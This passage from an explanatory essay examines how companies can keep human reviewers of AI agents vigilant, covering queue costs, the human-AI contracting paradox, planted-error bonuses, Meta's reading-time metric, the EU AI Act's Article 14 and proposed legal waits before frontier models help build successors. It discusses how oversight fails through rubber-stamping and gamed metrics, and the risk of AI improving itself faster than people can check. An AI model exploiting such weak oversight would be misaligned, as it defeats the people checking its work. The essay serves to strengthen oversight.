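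At the booking company, the equivalent would be software that picks the reviewer, a reviewer whose salary and appraisal don't depend on the product team, and a second engineer who rechecks a sample of decisions. These measures would stop requesters from seeking out lenient reviewers, as drivers did with vehicle inspectors, but would lengthen the queue. By the earlier formulas, if requests are assigned at random to two reviewers, 10 an hour each, people wait 25 minutes on average, compared with 11 minutes if both reviewers take the next request from a shared queue. If the same two people also rechecked a fifth of each other's decisions, at five minutes each, they would have no spare time and the queue would tend to keep growing, so the rechecks need their own staff.

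### The price of attention

Rechecks could expose careless auditors in Gujarat because emissions were often higher than the auditors reported. They are much less likely to expose a careless reviewer when an agent is nearly always right, because someone who approves everything unread will have an almost perfect record.

The pay needed to keep a person vigilant rises sharply as the AI becomes more reliable, according to Knowledge at Wharton's summary of work by Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon. The Wharton business school professors call this the human-AI contracting paradox.

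A simple example shows why. Suppose a proper check costs the reviewer $2 worth of effort and always finds an error if there is one. The company pays a reward for every request that turns out to be right. Checking affects the reward only when the request is faulty, so:

gain from checking = error rate × reward

To make the check worth $2 to the reviewer, the reward has to be at least $2 divided by the error rate. That is $100 per request if 2 per cent of requests are faulty, and $2,000 if one in a thousand is. Because nearly all requests are right, the company pays this reward almost every time.

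According to Knowledge at Wharton, a rational manager might respond by limiting AI use, dropping the human check, or even choosing a less reliable system that keeps people alert. Bastani and Cachon offer a more attractive suggestion, which is to make AI predictably strong at some tasks and weak at others so that reviewers know where to look.

*Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (Yin, Su and Li, 2026) proves that cleverer payment rules don't solve the problem if they depend only on how many of the reviewer's results are right. The proof covers bonuses that rise steeply with accuracy, random spot checks of ordinary requests, and pay based on agreement with other reviewers. It assumes that pay can't fall below zero, so the company can't fine a reviewer more than it pays.

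Diligent and lazy reviewers usually end up with the same record. If one request in a thousand is faulty, a reviewer who reads nothing will still have a perfect record in about nine out of ten batches of 100. The payment rule can reward diligence only in the remaining one in ten, so the reward has to be large.

Yin and colleagues derive two lower limits on the expected payment, where *p* is the AI's error rate:

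- If pay rises in proportion to the number of correct results, and the reviewer values every dollar equally, the payment grows at least as fast as 1/*p*.
- Under any other rule that rewards more correct results, it grows at least as fast as the logarithm of 1/*p* for the same kind of reviewer.

Both limits grow without bound as errors become rarer, but the first grows much faster. When the error rate falls from 1 per cent to 0.01 per cent, the first limit rises a hundredfold while the second doubles.

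The analysis also assumes a fixed number of requests, but judging a reviewer on a longer record can reduce the pay needed per request. If one request in 1,000 is faulty, a bonus of about $3,200 for 1,000 requests without a missed error would make it worthwhile to check every one. That is $3.20 per request instead of $2,000. At 20 requests a day, the reviewer would earn the bonus after 50 working days. But if only one request in 100,000 were faulty, the record would have to cover about 20 years. The company would also have to learn of every missed error, and the reviewer would lose the whole bonus for missing just one.

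### Paying people to find planted errors

The remedy that Yin and colleagues propose is to create errors for the reviewer to find. The company deliberately makes a small share of the AI's outputs wrong, without telling the reviewer which, and pays a bonus for each one the reviewer corrects. The gain from checking then depends on how many errors the company plants, not on how many the AI makes:

gain from checking = share of planted errors × bonus

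If 5 per cent of requests contain a planted error, a $40 bonus makes each check worth $2.

| Share of the agent's own requests that are faulty | Cost per request if the company rewards correct results | Cost per request with 5% planted errors |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | $100 | $2 |
| 0.1% | $2,000 | $2 |
| 0.01% | $20,000 | $2 |

These figures leave out the reviewer's basic salary and the cost of making the planted errors. The company can make these errors by altering correct outputs, which is easy to do in bulk but may produce unnatural mistakes, or it can reuse mistakes the AI made in the past. Yin and colleagues suggest mixing the two. Reviewers should find it hard to recognise a reused mistake without doing the required check.

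The mathematics is sound, but nobody has yet shown that reviewers respond to bonuses as it predicts. Yin and colleagues tested their method on data from an election survey and from protein research. It reached the same statistical precision as the alternatives with about 80 per cent less money on the survey data and about 70 per cent less on the protein data. In both tests, they assumed a formula for how much effort people make for a given bonus.

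The scheme also needs a change before it would work at an approval gate. Yin and colleagues had in mind people who label data and must supply the right answer to earn the bonus. A reviewer at a gate can only approve or refuse, and could collect every bonus by refusing everything. The company should therefore pay the bonus only if the reviewer identifies what is wrong, and should track how often reviewers refuse harmless requests.

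Planted errors take up reviewing time too. For the reviewer with 11 requests an hour, 5 per cent more requests would raise the average wait from 55 minutes to more than two hours. The company could plant errors only in quiet periods, but then it would learn nothing about how people review when they are busy, which is when they are most likely to hurry.

### Timing the reading as well as the wait

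Measuring how long people read takes less effort than planting errors. Meta began measuring reading time when it set out to speed up code review. In early 2021, the median code change there waited only a few hours for reviewers, but the slowest quarter took up to a day longer. Engineers whose slowest reviews took longest were the least satisfied.

The company's main target was to shorten the time spent in review. To guard against rubber-stamping, it also tracked "Eyeball Time", the same measure of reading time as in its experiments on choosing reviewers. Reading time should stay the same if reviews get faster because people start sooner, but fall if people are skimming.

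Meta used both measures to test NudgeBot, a program that sends a chat message to likely reviewers when a change has had no response for 24 hours. The trial ran for 28 days, with about 15,000 developers in the group that got reminders and 16,000 in the comparison group. Meta kept people who often review each other's work in the same group where it could, because a reminder to one developer also affects the colleagues waiting for that developer's review.

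DX's *Accelerating Code Reviews With Nudges* reports that, with nudges, changes spent 6.8 per cent less time in review and received a first response 9.9 per cent sooner. The share of changes that took over three days to close fell by 11.9 per cent. Reading time did not fall significantly. Meta gave the nudging tool to all its developers.

The trial is good evidence that a company can shorten waits without an obvious drop in attention, because a reminder affects the time before anybody looks. The 6.8 per cent result was only just statistically significant, though the other two were clearer. The trial could also have missed a small fall in reading time, and DX doesn't give the range of uncertainty.

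Eyeball Time has weaknesses as a safeguard. It adds up everyone's reading, so three people who skim can produce the same total as one who reads closely. An open window also doesn't prove that anybody is reading. If a company judged individual reviewers by this measure, they could leave requests open without reading them. Meta used it to compare large groups, where nobody gains much by gaming it.

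The measure is most useful when a change to the review process could encourage haste. Another of Meta's tools shows reviewers their next code change as soon as they finish one. Meta reports that the tool raised the number of review actions per day by 17 per cent, but doesn't say what happened to reading time, so the increase could reflect less time lost between reviews or less time spent on each one.

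### Spare reviewers or a charge per request

A company that finds its reviewers hurrying has to give them more time or send them fewer requests. It can give them more time by paying for spare reviewer capacity, or reduce requests by charging teams for the reviewer time they use.

In the earlier example with 11 requests an hour, adding a second reviewer shortened the wait about as much as hurrying did. The second reviewer was worth the extra pay if about one request in ten left a colleague idle.

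But both reviewers would then be idle for more than half the day, and a manager looking for savings will notice. Rechecks and planted errors are good work for these hours because reviewers can set them aside whenever a real request comes in.

Charging teams has a sound economic basis, since a team that sends a request takes up the reviewer's time and delays everyone else. With one reviewer who needs five minutes per request, an additional request delays the others by a total of:

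arrival rate / (service rate − arrival rate)²

If delay costs 10 cents a minute per request and the reviewer's time costs $1 a minute, the full cost of one more request is:

| Requests per hour | Reviewer's time | Delay to other requests | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | $5 | $1 | $6 |
| 10 | $5 | $15 | $20 |
| 11 | $5 | $66 | $71 |

A charge at these rates would make teams think before sending trivial requests at busy times, but it would also deter requests they ought to send. Suppose a request has a 2 per cent chance of containing an error that would cost the team $1,000, and that the reviewer catches 80 per cent of errors. The review is worth $16 to the team, so the team would pay a charge of $6 but not $20. If the same error would also cost customers $9,000, the review is worth $160 to the team and customers combined, and should go ahead even at a charge of $71. Charging therefore makes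 the problem of outside losses worse if teams can decide whether to request a review.

Making approval compulsory only partly solves this, because teams can change the action to avoid the rule. In Besanson's example, purchase orders of €50,000 or more need approval. A team that had to pay for each approval could split a €60,000 order into two.

A better arrangement may be to charge each team a fixed amount for every agent it runs, whether or not the agent requests approval, and use the money to pay for a shared pool of reviewers, much like the central fund in Gujarat. The team would then save nothing by skipping a review, but it would also have no financial reason to hold back pointless requests, so the company would have to limit those through its rules for what needs approval. A charge per request makes more sense for low-stakes work, where the team itself bears the consequences of any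 mistake.

All of this is calculated from a simple queue model. Real teams might react more strongly to a visible charge than to a delay of the same value, or might not notice the charge if it comes out of a budget they don't manage.

### What Article 14 requires

Companies might neglect all these measures if nobody requires them to protect reviewers. The most prominent legal duty is in Article 14 of the EU's AI Act. It covers AI systems the Act classes as high-risk, including many used in hiring, education, policing and essential services. It probably wouldn't cover an agent that updates a booking database.

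Providers must design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The person in charge must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it. The Act originally set August 2026 as the start date for most high-risk systems, but EU lawmakers have since moved to postpone it to December 2027 for the uses listed above and to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

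Article 14 doesn't specify how long a review should take or how many requests one person may handle. Its closest thing to a staffing rule applies to systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features. At least two people must normally confirm a match from such a system before anyone acts on it. Article 26 requires organisations that use high-risk systems to give oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. "Support" could include enough time, but the Act doesn't specify this.

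Besanson argues that the word "effective" already implies enough staff. On this reading, a company breaks the spirit of Article 14 if it fails his staffing test because its reviewers typically answer too late for anybody to undo the action. Letting unanswered requests through would do the opposite of what the law is meant to do.

This is a sensible interpretation, but a company can't rely on regulators to adopt it. Besanson acknowledges that legal scholars disagree about how to turn the Act's wording into working rules, and says his design doesn't certify compliance. His test also measures only whether the answer arrives in time, so a reviewer who approves everything in ten seconds would pass it.

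A legal minimum review time would be hard to set, because five minutes is far too long for a spelling correction and may be too short for a decision about someone's benefits. Reviewers could also easily satisfy the rule by leaving a window open without reading it. Regulators could instead require companies to record the length of the queue, the time reviewers spend reading and the share of planted errors they catch. That would at least reverse the emphasis of the drug and planning laws described earlier, which gave reviewers a deadline but no protected time.

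### When every developer has to wait

An organisation that reviews carefully can still lose to a competitor that doesn't. Law can remove this disadvantage by making everyone wait. The boldest current proposal of this kind concerns the development of AI models themselves.

On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an outline for a US law on the most advanced AI. One of its five principles is that a company would have to wait before using a much stronger new model to help build the next one, so that AI doesn't improve itself faster than people can check the results. VandeHei and Allen (2026) report in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* that the proposed wait is 60 to 90 days.

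The case for a common rule is easiest to see with two developers. Suppose one leads the other by 90 days, and each could wait 75 days to test its new model before putting it to work. The leader's advantage afterwards would be:

| | Rival doesn't wait | Rival waits |
|---|---|---|
| **Leader doesn't wait** | 90 days | 165 days |
| **Leader waits** | 15 days | 90 days |

Whatever the rival does, the leader's lead will be 75 days shorter if the leader waits than if it doesn't. The rival also loses 75 days by waiting. Both might prefer that everyone test for longer, but neither gains by doing so alone. If the law makes both wait, both get time to test and the lead stays at 90 days.

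Anthropic's behaviour is consistent with this. It has adopted a voluntary 14-day wait before using a new frontier model for research on making future models more capable. That is less than a quarter of the minimum Amodei wants for everyone. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* that the company has also delayed training its next generation of models by at least six weeks. Amodei called that delay "very substantial", because the leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. He describes the 14-day wait as an experiment that may be extended, so competition may not be the only reason it is short.

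Competition can also push companies towards caution. Amodei (2026) argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that firms copy each other's safety practices when these attract staff and customers. But Amodei also accepts that commercial pressure to cut corners is real, and says the only way to ensure compliance by all companies "is to mandate it in law".

David Sacks, who co-chairs the US president's council on science and technology, calls the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that large companies would use regulation to keep out smaller ones. He argues that the requirements impose fixed costs, which a big laboratory can spread over one family of models but businesses with many small custom models could not afford. He has also resisted having government take over the job. CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe* reports that view from September, along with the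 remark that fears about AI were "becoming a panic". However, if safety is left to each developer, each still bears the economic cost of waiting.

Sacks's charge fits some parts of the plan better than others. Audits and outside evaluators who work inside a company are largely fixed costs. A waiting period takes time rather than fees, although a young company with little cash might find 75 days harder to survive than a rich one. According to Parekh's *AI* (2026), a newsletter post about the essay, the framework would apply only to companies at or near the frontier. If the final law kept that limit, most small custom models would be exempt. Much of the dispute would therefore depend on how the law defines the frontier.

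Which models the law covers would also determine whether it treats competitors equally. If it covered only models that exceed everything before them, the leader would have to wait, but a rival that reached the same level a month later might not. Waiting would then put the leader at a disadvantage again. To avoid this, the law would have to apply the same wait to every developer that reaches a given level of capability.

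A US law would not bind developers in China. Parekh reports Amodei's view that US companies are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of them. If Chinese developers didn't wait, two to six waiting periods of 60 to 90 days would use up that lead, assuming nothing else changed. Lifland (2026) argues in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* that making AI safe will take many years of slower progress and therefore probably requires an international agreement. Lifland would pause development as soon as possible while governments try to negotiate one. Amodei rejects a pause as infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might get ahead.

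Häggström (2026) objects in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* that the voluntary 14-day wait is hopelessly inadequate. A shared rule removes the competitive reason to keep the wait short, but it doesn't show how long testing should take. It also doesn't ensure that anyone uses the time to test, so the waiting period depends on the plan's audits and evaluators.

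Enforcement may be the hardest part. Leicht (2026) complains in *Putting Pacing Into Practice* that nobody has worked out what controlling the pace of AI would mean in practice. A regulator would have to decide, for example, whether an engineer may ask the new model to fix a bug in the software that trains its successor. A company that broke the rule without being caught would gain up to 90 days on competitors that obeyed it.
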